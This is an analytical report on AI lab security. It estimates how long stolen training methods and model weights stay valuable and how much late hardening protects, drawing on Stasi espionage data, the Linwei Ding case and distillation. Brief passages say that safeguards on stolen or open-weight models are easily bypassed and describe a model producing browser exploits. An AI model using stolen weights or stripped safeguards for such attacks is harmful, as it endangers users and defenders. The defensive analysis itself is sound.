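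A seven-month gap between developers can also overstate the gap between their methods. A developer with fewer chips than its rivals needs good methods to get that close, so its methods may be less than seven months behind. Labs should probably assume that ordinary technical secrets stay valuable for four to thirteen months, and expect a few to fall well outside that range.

### Knowledge that does not go out of date

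Many improvements add to older methods, although the decay formula treats them as replacements. The attention mechanism has been part of language models for years, and newer techniques have made it more efficient without replacing it. A thief could still use a stolen idea of this kind in every model it trains ten years later. But the idea would stop giving the thief an advantage once competitors learned it too, and a widely used idea is hard to keep secret as engineers change jobs. For a foundational idea, the lab should estimate how long it is likely to stay secret, which the annual rate of improvement in methods does little to predict.

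Methods that nobody else has found keep their value longest. Suppose there is a fixed chance each month that another developer finds or publishes a given method. The table shows how likely it is that the method is still unknown to the thief's other rivals after one year and after the 44 months between April 2023 and December 2026.

| Chance of discovery each month | Still secret after 12 months | Still secret after 44 months |
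|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 1% |
| 5% | 54% | 10% |
| 2% | 78% | 41% |

These monthly chances are illustrative, but they show why an average can mislead. If a thief took 100 methods, of which 90 had a 10% monthly chance of discovery and ten had a 2% chance, about five would still be secret after 44 months, and four of those would be from the ten obscure methods. The lab may also have dropped some of the five, and a method that was useful only with 2023 hardware may be worthless to everybody. The lab's researchers can check this quickly, since they know which of the older methods they still use and which of those they have seen in papers.

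A thief can also benefit from learning what failed. The comments on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act say that lengthy research proving that a process does not work could be of great value to a competitor. In *La Calhene, Inc. v. Spolyar* (1996), a federal court wrote that such knowledge helps to avoid similar blind alleys later. In the tape recorder case, the lower court had banned Winston's engineers from using their knowledge of Mincom's mistakes. The appeals court removed that part of the ban because the engineers could not keep such knowledge out of their work, so enforcing it would have meant stopping them from developing recorders at all.

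Most experiments at an AI lab do not improve the model, so its records contain many failures. If a rival plans 50 equally large experiments for the next three months, and stolen notes show that 20 of them have already failed, it can use 40% of its planned computing power on something else. Old failures can also mislead, because an idea that did not work on a small model in 2023 may work on a much larger one now. The notes are still better than no guide, and published papers are unlikely to replace them, because researchers publish far fewer failures than successes.

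The longest-lasting gain may come from faster research during the head start. If a stolen method halves the computing power each experiment needs, a rival limited by computing power could run a year's worth of experiments in six months. The rival would keep the results of the extra experiments after the method becomes public. The gain is smaller if the rival is short of good researchers or ideas.

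Whether the benefit of stolen knowledge fades depends on how the rival makes progress. Suppose a rival six months behind steals everything the leader knows. If it normally advances by copying the leader's published work and models, six months later it will be roughly where it would have been without the theft. If its researchers can build on the stolen methods as quickly as the leader's own staff, it can catch up and keep pace. Chinese developers probably fall somewhere in between. 80,000 Hours describes them as inventive and credits DeepSeek with getting more out of fewer chips, but also says they depend heavily on distillation.

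Even incomplete notes may become more useful over time. A lawyer writing in the National Law Review warns that AI systems can fill in the missing parts of stolen code, so a thief no longer needs the complete secret. The lawyer's clients suspect that this has happened, but the article does not describe a tested case. AI could plausibly fill gaps in stolen training methods too, but the benefit would be limited. The thief would still have to test the steps a capable model proposed, and by then might have found an equally good method in a paper.

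### Stolen model weights

A stolen model goes out of date as a product within months. Customers have little reason to pay for it once the lab releases a better one, or once a free open-weight model matches it. At the average gap of four months, this would happen before the thief could build much of a business. *Open-weight models*, a collection of Epoch AI's research, also reports that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the leading models' performance within a year.

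A stolen model keeps its abilities as its market value falls, and it can cause harm even when better models are available. Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws in the Firefox browser after the fixes appeared in public code but before they reached users. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks for six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each, even though it was six to seven months behind the leading closed models in hacking ability. Each attack needed only one click from the victim.

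The Decoder reports that safeguards on open-weight models are easy to bypass because nobody controls who uses them. The same would be true of stolen weights.

The head-start measure still applies to these dangers, but it shows only how much the theft added. Once an open-weight model is equally good at hacking, criminals can download it, so the stolen model gives its owner little extra ability. Until then, the thief can attack with abilities that few defenders have been able to test against their own systems. AISI's gap of four to seven months is a reasonable estimate of this period for hacking, but it is an average for ordinary times. AISI says that two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight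 model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. A thief who took weights just after such a jump would have kept an advantage for longer than the average.

Some abilities may never become freely available. A lab may have an internal model trained specially to find software flaws, or one whose knowledge of biology it considers too dangerous to release. Other developers may also decide not to publish such a model, or governments may stop them. The thief's copy could then remain one of the few outside a lab, however old it was. Software makers can fix the flaws that an old hacking model finds, but they have no comparable fix for a model that helps somebody make a biological weapon. The lab should not assume that the danger from weights like these will pass when its next model comes out.

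## What a rival can do with stolen methods

A stolen method saves a rival time only if the rival has people who can interpret the documents, enough computing power to apply the method and an organisation willing to rely on it. Even then, the rival may gain little if it would soon have learned the method from a paper or a new employee.

### What a thief needs besides the documents

Engineers write internal notes for colleagues who already know the project, so the notes leave out much of what an outsider would need, such as what the abbreviations mean and which ideas the lab adopted or dropped. Suppose stolen notes describe 100 ideas, of which ten worked. A rival with no experience of large training runs may have to test all 100. A researcher who has trained similar models might narrow them down to 20 by reading the notes.

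Computing power limits how much a rival gains from stolen methods. A method that makes training 1.5 times as efficient is equivalent to 50,000 extra chips for a developer with 100,000, but only 5,000 for a developer with 10,000. A rival with a tenth of a lab's chips could steal every method the lab had and still do only about a tenth as much training. Some methods are also useful only above a certain scale, so a technique for keeping 50,000 chips working in step doesn't help a company that has 2,000.

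An organisation that receives stolen methods has to trust material it cannot openly discuss. An intelligence service may pass on only a summary to protect its source, and the engineers who receive it cannot question the people who wrote the original. A company with customers or investors abroad may refuse the material for fear of lawsuits and sanctions. The Soviet Union ran many successful espionage operations during the Cold War but struggled to use the results, according to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017). Its acquisitions often led to technical dead ends.

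### What East Germany gained from its spies

East Germany was better organised for using stolen technology. Its companies sent wish lists to the Stasi, the Ministry for State Security, which set up a branch office inside the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena. In November 1986 a professor there, Wolfgang Biermann, applied for documents and samples of the one-megabit memory chip. Informants delivered chip technology and a sample between May and September 1988, and the Stasi recorded the request as partly fulfilled. So even with good organisation and a precise request, East Germany waited about a year and a half for the first of these deliveries.

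Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, estimated what the whole programme was worth. They drew on the Stasi's database of scientific and technical information from the West, which lists 189,725 items received between 1968 and 1989, with the date, the informant's code name and keywords for each. They used the keywords to match about 152,000 items to 16 industries. Two thirds of the matched items concerned computers and electronics.

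For each industry, they compared total factor productivity in East and West Germany. Total factor productivity is the part of output not explained by the amount of labour and capital, so it rises when a factory makes more with the same workers and machines. They then tested whether the gap narrowed more in industries about which the Stasi had recently received more information, relative to their output. They allowed for how far behind each industry started and for its own research, measured by patent applications.

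The Stasi might have concentrated on industries that were about to improve anyway, which would make spying look more useful than it was. Glitz and Meyersson therefore repeated the analysis using only informants who were already active at the start of the period. They also used sudden departures of informants, which changed the flow of information for reasons that probably had little to do with an industry's prospects. Both methods gave somewhat larger effects, according to the 2017 version of their paper. They also tested whether East German spying affected the gap between West Germany and other developed countries, which it should not have, and found no effect.

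An East German industry that received 1.4 more pieces of intelligence per million euros of output (one standard deviation) narrowed its productivity gap with West Germany by about 7 percentage points on a logarithmic scale. Without the espionage, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. For example, a ratio of 40% would have been about 35%. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) puts the total return at roughly 10 billion euros a year.

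The 2017 version estimated a smaller effect. It found that the average gap was still 189% in 1989, after two decades of theft, and would have been only 6.3 percentage points larger without the spying. Economists had to reconstruct East German output from confidential documents because the published statistics served as propaganda. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size.

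Most of the benefit came from relatively few high-quality items, so measuring a theft by the number of files or gigabytes can be misleading. A thief could get less from thousands of routine documents than from one page. The median informant supplied four items, while the most productive, who worked at the East German embassy in Washington, supplied 5,344.

The effect was stronger in industries that were already closer to the West German level, probably because their engineers could understand the material and had the equipment to use it. But the spying also displaced East Germany's own research, and industries that received more stolen information tended to apply for fewer patents. The historian Kristie Macrakis argues that the programme ultimately failed because scientific progress needs an openness that secret work does not allow. Glitz and Meyersson consider it a success overall. Their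 estimates of the productivity gain hardly change when they take research into account, which suggests that the lost research did little harm to productivity at the time. More harm might have appeared later if East Germany had not ceased to exist in 1990.

### How far the result carries over to AI

The percentage does not carry over to today, because East Germany had a planned economy, communist countries faced a trade embargo, and spies worked differently. According to the Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage*, Glitz and Meyersson acknowledge these differences but still think the study is relevant, especially to countries with strong central governments such as China and Russia.

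The embargo matters most when comparing East Germany with a Chinese AI developer. East Germany had little trade with the West, little Western investment and few Western workers moving in, so it had few lawful ways to learn what it stole. A Chinese AI developer can read papers, download open models and hire people who have worked in American labs. Stealing secrets of the same quality should therefore add less to what the developer would have known anyway.

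The finding about closeness to the leader suggests the opposite. The best Chinese developers are only months behind the best American ones, and their engineers could probably use most of what they stole. US limits on chip exports also make methods that save computing power especially valuable to them, much as the embargo made the Stasi's deliveries valuable to East German factories. A developer several years behind would have more to learn from the same documents but be less able to apply them.

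East German and West German companies seldom competed for the same customers, and the spying had no measurable effect on West German productivity. AI developers do compete, so a theft could hurt the victim even if the thief gained little. In *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, Kao and Tadepalli (2025) studied 164 publicly known cases of attempted espionage against US firms, about four fifths of them attributed to China. Within five years of a successful theft, the victim's revenue and research spending were about 40% lower than those of similar firms. They found no such decline in firms where the attempt failed, which is good evidence that the theft itself did the damage.

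US exports in the affected sectors fell by 60% over a decade, but Chinese exports in those sectors did not rise on net. The 60% figure is hard to accept in full, because a theft from one company would have to more than halve a whole sector's exports. The losses were worst in industries that spent relatively little on research. Kao and Tadepalli think faster-moving industries lose less because their technology soon goes out of date anyway. This probably applies to AI, where methods age quickly, although no AI lab is old enough to provide a decade of data. The researchers could study only thefts that were detected and reported, so a state agency that was never caught may have gained more than these cases suggest.

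### Knowledge in people and knowledge in code

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, by the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), gives a reason to expect little from stolen documents. Explicit knowledge is what people can put into words, symbols or files, and so can copy. Tacit knowledge is what they have not written down, and perhaps cannot, so stolen documents do not contain it. For example, an experienced engineer may know from the sound of a machine that it is about to fail without being able to explain how they know.

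MacKenzie and Spinardi drew on the history of nuclear weapons and the recollections of weapons designers. They argue that if everybody stopped designing such weapons and no new generation learned from the old one, a country that later wanted them would partly have to reinvent them, even with the old documents. The Manhattan Project had underestimated how much skill the work needed. In The Independent, they recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems the physicists had not expected.

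A weapons programme also needs things that no document can supply. According to Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, these include physicists, computing power, money and institutions able to run a large construction project. American industrial spies who toured Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries looked for workers who could run and repair the new machines, as well as for the machines themselves.

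Andrew Grotto, who worked on cybersecurity in the Obama and Trump White Houses, made the opposite case for AI in Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024). Someone who steals a chip manufacturer's secrets still needs the means to build the hardware, but AI, he said, is different because "it's code, and those innovations can be repurposed pretty rapidly". A program contains every step the computer has to take, including steps its author didn't think worth explaining, so a thief who can run it doesn't need to understand all of it.

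Both arguments are right about some of what a lab owns.

| Stolen asset | Which argument fits better | What the thief still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Grotto's | Chips and software to run the model |
| Complete training code with its settings | Mostly Grotto's | Similar chips, suitable data and engineers who can adapt the code |
| A short description of a method | Grotto's for an expert team, tacit knowledge for others | Tests at the thief's own scale |
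| Chat messages and meeting notes | Mostly tacit knowledge | People who can tell which ideas the lab kept |
| Chip and data-centre designs | Mostly tacit knowledge | Factories, suppliers and experienced operators |
| Researchers' sense of what to try next | Tacit knowledge | The researchers themselves |

A rival with the complete training code may still lack the knowledge to use it well. A large training run may last for months, and somebody has to notice when it is going wrong and decide whether to stop it. The code may not record why the engineers chose a particular setting, so a thief who changes the size of the model may not know which settings to change with it. AI coding agents can shorten this work by explaining the code and suggesting repairs, which makes Grotto's argument stronger now than it was in 2024, although they cannot supply the chips.

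After a theft, an estimate of the rival's head start should depend mainly on whether the thief got something that runs. For working code taken from a repository, the estimate should be close to the full time the rival would otherwise need to learn the methods. For fragments of a conversation it should be shorter, unless the rival has people who could almost have written them.

### Linwei Ding's files from Google

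Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, took several of these kinds of documents. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026), he copied more than 2,000 pages to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. They covered the design of Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. These documents described the hardware and software Google uses to train large models, so the theft did not directly give him a better model.

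In June 2022 Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. In 2023 he founded his own, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, while still working for Google. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, a Zhisuan document from November 2023 referred to experience with Google's 10,000-chip platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting the company, an intern used his identification card to make him appear to be at the office. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

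In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. The FBI called it the first conviction on economic espionage charges related to AI. But in August Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him on the espionage counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as finding no indication at trial that Ding's colleagues in China were connected to the government or that Ding meant to give it secrets. He found that the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding wanted "to make money off the Chinese government".

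The trade secret convictions stand. On 1 September Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison, more than the usual range of zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding*. The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, and Ding is appealing his conviction.

The evidence that a Chinese company benefited is thin. On 19 October the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other companies. Business Standard's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026) quotes the department's statement that Zhisuan "has knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" the theft of trade secrets. A company could meet this description by taking part without gaining anything. China's commerce ministry said that the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets.

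Zhisuan developed a software platform to help train AI models, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. The files on software for coordinating chips could have helped with that, but nobody seems to have shown publicly that the platform used them. The State Department says the start-up programme MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money for a stake in the company, but MiraclePlus denies investing. US prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024, about three months after he left Google, so Zhisuan had little time to turn the plans into a working system.

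Ding could understand the documents he had, but he lacked the computing power and organisation to use them. A start-up looking for seed money could not manufacture Google's chips or buy 10,000 others. The same files would probably have been far more useful to an established company that already ran large data centres, because its engineers could have picked out the few designs they needed. Such a company would also have had less reason to advertise the source to investors.

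### What the rival would have gained anyway

Distillation, or training on another model's answers, lets a rival copy some of what a method achieves without learning the method. The rival's model gains some of the reasoning or programming skill that may have taken the lab years of research to develop.

In February 2026 Anthropic said that rivals had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers in more than 16 million exchanges. That averages about 667 exchanges per account, or seven a day if each account operated for three months, which could easily pass for ordinary use. If the average answer contained 1,000 tokens, the rivals would have collected about 16 billion tokens, at a cost of about $400,000 if the price was $25 per million. The account and exchange counts are Anthropic's own, and they cannot include accounts that it failed to identify.

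Distillation requires querying a model, so a rival can't start until the lab releases it, but a thief can take a method months earlier. A model's answers also reveal little about how the lab trained it efficiently, and nothing about a method that halves the computing power needed for training but leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. The theft of efficiency methods therefore still matters even if rivals were already distilling the lab's models.

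Papers and open models fill part of this gap. A paper can explain an efficiency method, and an open model reveals its architecture and some of the techniques that produced it. But labs choose what to publish and may hold back what they consider most valuable.

Hiring transfers tacit knowledge that documents leave out. Kao and Tadepalli mention that the US chemical industry reached the technological frontier in the nineteenth century partly by hiring German chemists, who brought trade secrets with them. An engineer who changes jobs without taking any files still remembers which approaches failed. Companies do not seem to restrict this movement of knowledge after a theft. Kao and Tadepalli found that targeted firms were no less likely to patent with inventors in China or elsewhere abroad, and found no evidence that firms screened out employees they thought might spy.

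The diffusion share, s, describes how much of a lab's progress reaches a rival by these routes. It is the share of the lab's new methods that the rival obtains through distillation, papers, open models and hiring within a given period, such as a year. Since some methods matter far more than others, each should count in proportion to the improvement it brings:

s = gains from new methods that reach the rival by these routes / gains from all the lab's new methods

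Suppose a lab finds ten methods in a year, and two of them account for 60% of its improvement. If a rival learns the other eight from papers, s is 40%, although the rival has 80% of the methods. If the rival copies half the effect of a method through distillation, half of that method's contribution counts toward s. Fraudulent accounts are unlawful and Anthropic does not tolerate them, but s includes what a rival gains through them because stricter control of files and networks does not stop them. Checking customers more carefully might reduce that gain.

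Methods that a rival discovers independently do not count towards s, which makes s hard to measure from outside. Suppose a rival's methods stay seven months behind a lab's for several years. The rival must then be gaining about a year's worth of progress each year. If it stole nothing, s would be 70% if its own research supplied 30% of that progress, and 40% if its own research supplied 60%. The gap would be seven months in both cases. Undetected theft would make s even harder to estimate.

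The evidence on distillation suggests that the share s is substantial for skills that show in a model's answers, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of it for any lab. The share is also larger over longer periods, because methods keep spreading.

A lab can make a better estimate than outsiders can. It can list the methods it adopted two years ago, weight each by how much it improved the lab's models, and check which ones appeared in papers or open models within a year. It should also ask recent recruits from other companies which of the methods were already familiar there, without asking them to reveal their former employers' secrets. This will miss methods that rivals use without publishing, so the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, though methods that rivals discovered independently and published can push it up.

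The lab should make separate estimates for skills that customers can see and for methods that only save computing power, because distillation spreads those skills much faster. It should also try several values of s, such as 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The rival misses 70% of the gains from new methods at 0.3 and 10% at 0.9, unless it steals the methods or finds them itself.

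## Calculating what late hardening still protects

A lab can estimate what hardening still protects with a few lines of arithmetic once it has a rough idea of what it lost and how much its rivals learn anyway. Nobody knows these inputs well, so the example below uses an invented lab, and every number is assumed.

In this calculation, a lab finishes hardening its systems on date T. A rival already has everything the lab knew before T but steals nothing afterwards. Some months later, on date A, the lab finalizes the training recipe for its next large model, the one that matters. A is the start of training, not the end, because a method researchers discover halfway through a long training run usually has to wait for the next model.

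| Assumed input | Value |
|---|---|
| Date hardening takes effect (T) | 1 January 2027 |
| Date the lab fixes the recipe for the model that matters (A) | 1 July 2027 |
| Yearly improvement in training methods (g) | 3 times or 6 times |
| Share of new methods the rival learns without breaking in (s) | 0 or 0.5 |
| Methods and weights the rival had stolen by T | All |
| Methods the rival steals after T | None |
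| Chips | 100,000 each for the lab and the rival |
| Yearly breach rate for new model weights (h) | 0.5 or 0.1 |
| Time for which new weights are worth stealing | 6 months |

### Methods

The lab's methods keep improving after T, and the rival has to do without any improvements it cannot learn by other means. The advantage this gives the lab, in equivalent computing power, is

g^((A − T)(1 − s))

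with A − T in years. The values of g come from studies of past models, and s is the diffusion share. An advantage of 1.7 means that the rival needs 1.7 times as many chips as the lab to train an equally good model in the same time.

The share s appears in the exponent because improvements multiply. Suppose the lab finds two methods after T, and each halves the computing power needed for training. Together they make training four times as efficient. If the rival learns one of them, s is 0.5 and the rival's training becomes twice as efficient. The lab keeps a twofold advantage, which is 4^0.5.

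Without hardening, the thief in this example would have taken the new methods too, and the lab's advantage would be 1, meaning none. The table shows the advantage for three hardening dates.

| Hardening takes effect | g = 3, s = 0 | g = 6, s = 0 | g = 3, s = 0.5 | g = 6, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months before A | 3 | 6 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 6 months before A | 1.7 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 3 months before A | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.15 | 1.25 |

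If g is 3 and the rival learns nothing by other means, the rival needs 300,000 chips to match the lab's 100,000 when the lab hardens a year before A. It needs about 173,000 if the lab hardens six months before A, and about 132,000 if the lab hardens three months before. Each month of delay cuts the number of chips the rival needs by about 9% at g = 3 and 14% at g = 6.

Hardening hurts a rival less if the rival still learns half of the new methods, and each month of delay changes that rival's needs by only about 4% or 7%. Hardening a year before A gives no more protection against this rival than hardening six months before A gives against a rival that learns none of the new methods. At g = 3, hardening three months before A is worth about as much to the lab as 15,000 extra chips. That is a real benefit, but a large lab might buy that many chips in an ordinary order.

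The same hardening protects later models better. Suppose the lab finalizes the recipe for another model in July 2028, 18 months after T. More of its methods will have spread by then, so s might be 0.6 instead of 0.5, but at g = 3 the advantage would be 1.9, compared with 1.3 for the 2027 model. This assumes the hardening holds for all 18 months.

### Model weights

The example counts every model the lab stored before T as lost. This is a cautious rule, and a real lab may have good reason to think that most of its old weights are safe. For instance, 14 forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus gave a 7% chance that anybody would confirm by the end of 2026 that the AI agents behind July's attack on Hugging Face had copied OpenAI's weights. The question covers only one incident and only a confirmed theft, so the forecast is weak evidence about other thieves. A lab with good records can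 replace the rule with its own estimate of the probability of an unseen theft. If that is 17%, there is an 83% chance that hardening still protects the old weights from everybody.

For models that the lab trains after T, the calculation uses a yearly breach rate, h. A rate of 0.5 means that a thief would succeed about once every two years on average, and a rate of 0.1 means about once every ten years. If the rate is constant, the chance of at least one theft in t years is

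1 − e^(−ht)

where e is about 2.718. For six months' exposure, this gives 22% at h = 0.5 and 5% at h = 0.1. So if hardening lowers h from 0.5 to 0.1, it prevents about 17 thefts in every 100 such periods. A delay is expensive here too. If the lab completes its training in time but needs two more months to get h down to 0.1, the chance of theft over the six months is 11% instead of 5%.

| Time for which the weights are exposed | h = 0.5 | h = 0.31 | h = 0.1 |
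|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12% | 7% | 2% |
| 6 months | 22% | 14% | 5% |
| 12 months | 39% | 27% | 10% |
| 24 months | 63% | 46% | 18% |

The middle column is based on *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*. Under its definition, a lab has reached a security level when it has a 95% chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from stealing its weights within two months. If such attempts followed one another without a break, the 5% chance of failure on each would give a yearly theft rate of about 0.31. To lower that rate to 0.1, the lab would have to stop more than 98% of the attempts.

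No leading lab seems to be secure against state agencies yet. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and government-backed hackers using advanced techniques, and said that no leading developer had reached the required level, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). An h of 0.1 is therefore hard to justify against a determined state.

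An h of 0.5 has the opposite problem. If four labs had each faced that rate for two years, we would expect four thefts, with only about a 2% chance of none. Nobody has confirmed any, so either the rate is lower or the thefts have stayed secret. On Manifold, where people bet play money on future events, users can bet on whether any of four large developers will disclose a theft of its weights by hackers by the end of 2026. With about seven months left, the bets imply a 41% chance, or about 0.23 thefts a year for each company if the risk is spread evenly. One participant estimated 18%, or about 0.09 a year. Neither figure is conclusive, because few people took part and the question doesn't count thefts that a company misses or hides. A lab should calculate with both 0.1 and 0.5.

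### Credentials

Stolen credentials protect nothing until the lab replaces them, which restores the protection in full whatever the rate of progress. But a credential that the lab overlooks can make T later. If the lab hardens its systems on 1 January but an old service account can still open the main code repository until 1 March, T is 1 March for methods in that repository. With g = 3 and s = 0.5, this delay reduces the advantage from 1.32 to 1.20.

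An intruder may need only one working credential, so replacing 99% of them doesn't give the lab 99% of the protection. Cloudflare failed to replace four, and an intruder used them to reach its source code. The lab can limit the error this causes in its estimate by setting a separate T for each system, based on when the last exposed credential for that system stopped working.

### When only part of the old material leaked

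The rest of the calculations use g = 3, s = 0.5 and six months between T and A, which give an advantage of 1.32.

A thief may have missed the most valuable methods. OpenAI, for example, says it keeps its most sensitive projects outside the shared repository that Hacktron reached. Suppose the lab's methods were seven months ahead of the rival's at T and the thief got half of that lead, leaving 3.5 months. By A, the rival will have learned half of the remainder by other means, which leaves 1.75 months. The three months of new progress that the rival cannot learn bring the lead to 4.75 months, and the total advantage rises from 1.32 to 1.54.

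The extra advantage counts as protected by hardening, because the thief could otherwise have come back for the other half. It is the least certain part of the estimate, since it depends on knowing what the thief did not take.

### When hardening is partial

Few labs could harden enough in a single day to stop all theft. AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows AI companies' safety practices, found that the companies' published policies called for only SL3 or SL4, even for powerful models, and argued that a company cannot switch to SL5 as soon as it needs to. Dean estimated that moving from SL3 to SL5 would take about 12 months, even with a top-priority government effort.

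If the lab in the example needs the whole six months to phase in its controls, and the share of new methods the thief can steal falls steadily from all to none, the thief gets about half of those methods. The advantage is then 1.15, the same as if the lab had hardened completely three months before A.

Some leakage may continue after that. Dean's standard for protecting methods allows a lab to lose up to one of the ten most important kilobytes it produces in a month. If the thief gets a tenth of the methods it would otherwise lack, the advantage is 1.28, and if it gets half, the advantage is 1.15. Dean's figures of one kilobyte a month for methods and two terabytes a month for weights imply that stealing methods takes about two billion times less data, though he puts the difference at about a million times. A limit on outgoing data therefore does almost nothing to protect methods.

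Leaks by employees are the hardest to prevent. Dean assumes that between 0.5% and 1% of the employees who can see a US lab's most valuable methods are passing information to the other side. He based the lower figure on the approximate rate of spying on the Manhattan Project. If the rate were 1% and the lab cut access from 1,000 people to 200, the chance that at least one leaker remained would still be 87%. With 100 people, it would be 63%. These rates are guesses, but they show why cutting access by 80% may not cut leakage by nearly as much.

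Labs already seem to worry about this route. Hindustan Times' reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers whom it suspected of telling an outside researcher about its model designs. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information, but the three dispute its account. Anthropic agreed to give staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its employees, but excluded model architectures because it thought they were especially likely to leak.

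Hardening could also slow research, and that slowdown belongs in the estimate. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they would need to isolate systems, control their supply chains and restrict employees' access, according to The Free Press Journal. If these measures made the lab's research 10% slower, its methods would improve by a factor of 1.64 in six months instead of 1.73. The lab would lose about 5% against every competitor, including those that steal nothing, while its advantage over the thief would fall only from 1.32 to 1.28. So a small slowdown is worth accepting if the lab is fairly sure that a capable rival is stealing from it.

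### When the rival has less computing power

Suppose the rival has 25,000 chips and the lab has 100,000. The lab's total advantage is then 4 × 1.32, or about 5.3, but hardening accounts for only the 1.32. The lab would have the factor of four even if it left its repositories open. It can also widen its lead by adding computing power while it hardens. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. A lab that kept up this growth for six months while its rival stood still would gain a factor of 2.2, more than the 1.32 it gets from protecting its methods.

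A smaller rival may also gain less from each stolen method. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared older and newer training methods in small experiments. At a performance level that takes about 10^15 arithmetic operations to reach, all the innovations they tested together made training only about eight times as efficient as training an older type of network. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain for large models over roughly a decade. Gundlach and colleagues attribute much of the gap to scale, because the biggest improvement, the switch to the transformer design behind today's language models, improves efficiency far more in large training runs.

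For a rival that can train only small models, the lab should use a lower g. At g = 1.5, the advantage from hardening falls from 1.32 to 1.11. But any developer that could compete with a leading lab uses many millions of times as much computing power as the experiments did. The adjustment matters for a start-up or a university, but probably not for a large Chinese developer.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief without enough computing power to use a stolen method could sell it to somebody who has enough. The lab should therefore do the calculation for the best-equipped organisation that might plausibly end up with its methods.

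### When AI speeds up research

AI systems now do part of the work of improving AI. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) explains that Anthropic sorted the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and the company published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check them. Also in September, OpenAI said it had a system that could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people still setting the priorities.

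Neither company's figure can replace g. AI could lead a quarter of the work and speed up the whole by much less, because the people doing the rest may limit the overall pace. If AI does speed up research, more of the lab's progress falls after T, when hardening can protect it. If research ran at twice its earlier speed from T onwards, the six months between T and A would bring a year's worth of progress, and the advantage would rise from 1.32 to 1.73. Two thirds of the progress in the 12 months before A would then come after T, instead of half.

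A month's delay would also help the rival more, cutting the number of chips it needs by about 9%, compared with 4% at the old speed. A lab that expects its research to accelerate therefore has a reason to harden before it has produced most of the methods worth protecting.

It is unclear how much faster research will get. Tadepalli estimated that each doubling of total research effort has made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the minimum of 2 needed for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or staff. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of the simulations, though Tadepalli says this figure is not a probability. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which could be one of the main limits.

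Faster research also makes protecting the methods depend on protecting the weights. If the lab's best researcher is a model, a thief who steals its weights can use it to look for new methods, including some that the lab has just spent months protecting. The lab can therefore no longer make the two estimates separately and add them. A high h makes the advantage in methods less secure, and the six-month exposure window may be too short, because a model that can do research stays useful to a rival as long as it is better than the rival's own models.

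### Which input matters most

The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at the values for the 1.32 case.

| Input | Range | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening date | 3 to 12 months before A | 1.15 to 1.73 |
| Yearly improvement in methods (g) | 1.5 to 7.5 | 1.11 to 1.66 |
| Share learned by other means (s) | 0.9 to 0.3 | 1.06 to 1.47 |
| Speed of research after T | Unchanged to doubled | 1.32 to 1.73 |
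| Old lead that the thief took | All to half | 1.32 to 1.54 |
| New methods that still leak after T | Half to none | 1.15 to 1.32 |

The hardening date affects the answer most, and g affects it almost as much. This order depends on the ranges used, and someone who thought g could not be higher than 4 would rank it lower. The range for g comes from Tadepalli, who combined four estimates into a central value of about 2.5. In that paper, g was also the largest source of uncertainty. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether AI research can accelerate by itself, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%.

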